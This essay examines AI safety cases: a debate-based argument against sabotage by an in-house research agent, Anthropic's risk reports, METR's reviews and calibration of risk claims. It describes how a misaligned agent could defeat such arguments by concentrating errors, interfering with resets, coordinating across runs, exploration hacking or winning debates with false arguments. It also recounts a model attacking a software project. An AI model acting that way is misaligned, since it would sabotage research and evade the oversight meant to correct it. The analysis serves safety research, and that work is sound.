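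Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so nearly any flaw in the model can make all of them fail, and running a thousand copies gives no redundancy against it. The faulty CrowdStrike update did its damage in the same way, by putting the same flaw on many computers. A checker built by another company offers more protection, though it may share some of the model's mistakes. The developer can also limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few clinics first, or by capping the number of orders that version may place before pharmacists audit a sample.

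### A safety case that tolerates errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety argument on this idea of limited damage. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that made it. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger the paper analyses is sabotage, for example through faked results.

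The developers train the agent through debate. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each of them a probability. A model that imitates human judges settles the smallest claims, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
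3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do and k the number of decisions the agent makes before the next round of training can correct it. Stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned agent, grows no faster than ρk√T, so a hundred times as many decisions would bring only about ten times the loss. An imperfect objective adds a second term, ρε′T, which grows with every decision, so ρ has to be small for a long deployment to be safe.

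One order from the refill agent can at worst kill one patient. If injuries take a month to trace, k is about 8,300 orders, and a shared flaw could hurt that many people before anyone corrects it. A daily audit that reliably caught the flaw would reduce the number to about 270. The stakes may count as low for a health service, which the flaw can't destroy, but they are very high for a patient who could die from the wrong pills.

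Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors will remain after training, so they assume that each one is as harmful as the agent could make it. They then argue that sabotage requires some number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't take that many in one session. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 1%, and Z is 30. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a session is about one in five million. But an agent that concentrated its errors in some sessions could keep the same average rate and reach 30 in up to a third of sessions, because the average is 10 errors per session and 10 divided by 30 is a third. If the agent might be choosing when to err, only the second calculation is safe, unless the developers can show that ε holds within every session.

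Buhl and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Errors could add up across sessions if the agent interferes with the reset, or if separate runs coordinate without communicating because they run the same model. The final check on each paper has a similar weakness. A "checker" model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate removes random mistakes, but not those caused by a systematic blind spot in the judges.

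The first two claims also have gaps. A model could avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking), and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. A debater might also win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The proposed debate rules are meant to prevent such wins, but they work only for questions whose answers don't change when the estimator's probabilities shift slightly. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

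### What high stakes would add

If one action can cause a catastrophe, the last two claims fail. Correcting the agent after an error doesn't help if the first error is catastrophic, and it isn't obvious that any error rate above zero is low enough. The developers would need evidence that the agent will keep behaving well without further training, even in situations unlike any it has met.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument. The agent could propose several actions and have debaters examine them before it carries any out, so that errors are corrected before they cause harm. Developers could train on situations in which a model would behave badly if they had a method for finding them, which Buhl and colleagues already want as a defence against exploration hacking. They also think that an agent with a proven low error rate is probably not badly misaligned, since human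 judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones. The July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, is a reason for caution here, because the model made severe errors while pursuing an assigned task.

### How Anthropic words its risks

AI companies already deploy systems based on expected safety, and state most of their expectations in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same phrase in its later report on Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, it had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

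Anthropic supports the August rating with eight claims, most of them graded in the same way. For instance, it calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments, two of which support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". This is reasonable in principle, because several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If a reviewer starts with a 20% chance of misalignment and three further arguments each cut the odds by a factor of four, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

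But the good behaviour of earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment are both much weaker evidence if models can hide what they are doing. Anthropic's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do this. If the reviewer puts the chance that they do at 10%, and all three arguments are worthless in that case, the chance of misalignment is over 2% instead of 0.4%. The arguments share a cause of failure, as the valves did. This is hard to see from the wording because 0.4% and 2% could both be called "very unlikely".

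Another premise has already failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic found an 11-month gap, ending in April 2026, in the filters that should stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. A blog commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company then changed one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological risk to a worse one. No known attack resulted, so the earlier rating would look like a success if ratings were judged only by whether a catastrophe followed.

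### What outside reviewers could see

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

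Reviewers are limited by what the company shows them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

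METR had far more access when it examined the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have brought before. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version had a central estimate just below two. That version described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

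"Less than two" accurately reported the central estimate but left out nearly all the uncertainty. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

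METR's own estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers can't check the estimate, either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

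### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The day before the filing, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

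There is a good reason to let an expectation trigger a safety threshold. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had missed one in the past until afterwards. A simple rule shows how little certainty is needed. If precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth taking when the probability p of needing them satisfies

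pL > C.

If an accident would cause a loss 20 times the cost of a safeguard, a more than 5% chance of that accident is enough to justify the safeguard. Removing a safeguard is much harder to justify under the same rule, because the developer must show that the chance is below 5%. So an unsupported forecast may be a fair reason to add precautions but a poor one for removing them.

It is less clear what precautions will follow. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't include the future models' names, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or a date. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

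### A record worth checking

Anthropic has made too few risk judgements to show whether they are calibrated. The company published at least five risk reports between October 2025 and August 2026, and no known catastrophe followed any of them. If the true risk was 0.1% each time, the chance of five reports without a catastrophe is 99.5%. If it was 5% each time, the chance is still 77%, so the record hardly distinguishes a risk that many people would accept from one that almost nobody would. By the 3/n bound, it would take about 300 independent judgements, none followed by a catastrophe, to show that fewer than 1% of such ratings precede one, and reports that reuse the same arguments are not independent.

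A useful record would have to consist of smaller predictions that come true or fail within months. Before each release, a developer could give probabilities for statements like these:

- an audit will find that every filter described in the report was running
- the monitors will catch at least 90% of the attacks that an outside team plants
- an evaluator with full access will estimate the acceleration at less than a factor of two
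- no model will take a serious unsanctioned action during the next three months of internal use

If a company made 100 independent predictions at 90% confidence, about 90 should come true, give or take three by chance. If only 80 did, the company would be overconfident, and readers could discount its claims that something is "very unlikely" accordingly. If publishing a prediction would reveal secrets, the company could give it to an outside reviewer and publish it later. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview takes a step in this direction with a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

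Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research have a short and not very good record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. One miss can't show that these forecasters are badly calibrated, but both underestimated the acceleration, which is the dangerous direction in which to be wrong.

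Even a company with a long record of well-calibrated predictions about filters and test scores could be wrong about catastrophes, which depend on chains of events that no short-term prediction covers. Having the same evaluator assess several companies would make them easier to compare, but it would not provide any catastrophes to check predictions against. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of such assessments, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

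### Proof, estimates or better estimators?

Many engineers would consider it normal to deploy AI on the basis of an estimate, because we already judge the safety of bridges, drugs and reactors that way. Withholding a system can also cause harm, since a patient who can't renew a prescription may stop taking the medicine. This position is largely right for the refill agent, because its harms are limited and mostly traceable, a clinic can compare them with physicians' errors, and a staged release can be stopped early. The estimate still needs the kind of support that IEC 61508 requires for a valve, and at present a developer would have to build much of that support from scratch.

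The case for requiring verified guarantees is strongest where failure is irreversible and every copy of a system could fail together. There the expected harm comes almost entirely from unlikely cases, about which testing and track records provide the least evidence. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI are right that a company's report of "very low" risk is not enough assurance when civilisation is at stake. But a guarantee holds only within its world model, so for broad harms, relying on it still requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. Guarantees are most convincing for narrow claims, such as that a program cannot send a certain kind of order or reach a certain network. Someone who insists on a guarantee against catastrophe in general is, for now, arguing against deploying the most dangerous systems at all, which is a consistent position that its supporters should state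 openly.

Better estimators could change this, and ARC's programme is aimed at the hardest part of the problem, which is detecting flaws that all copies of a model share. Such a flaw is in the weights, so an estimator that analyses the weights might find it even if no test ever triggered it. No such estimator works on a modern language model, so a developer releasing a model next month can't rely on one. The developer can still reduce the harm from a wrong estimate by giving the model less access, auditing it more often and keeping a way to switch off every copy, though these measures don't make the estimate more accurate.
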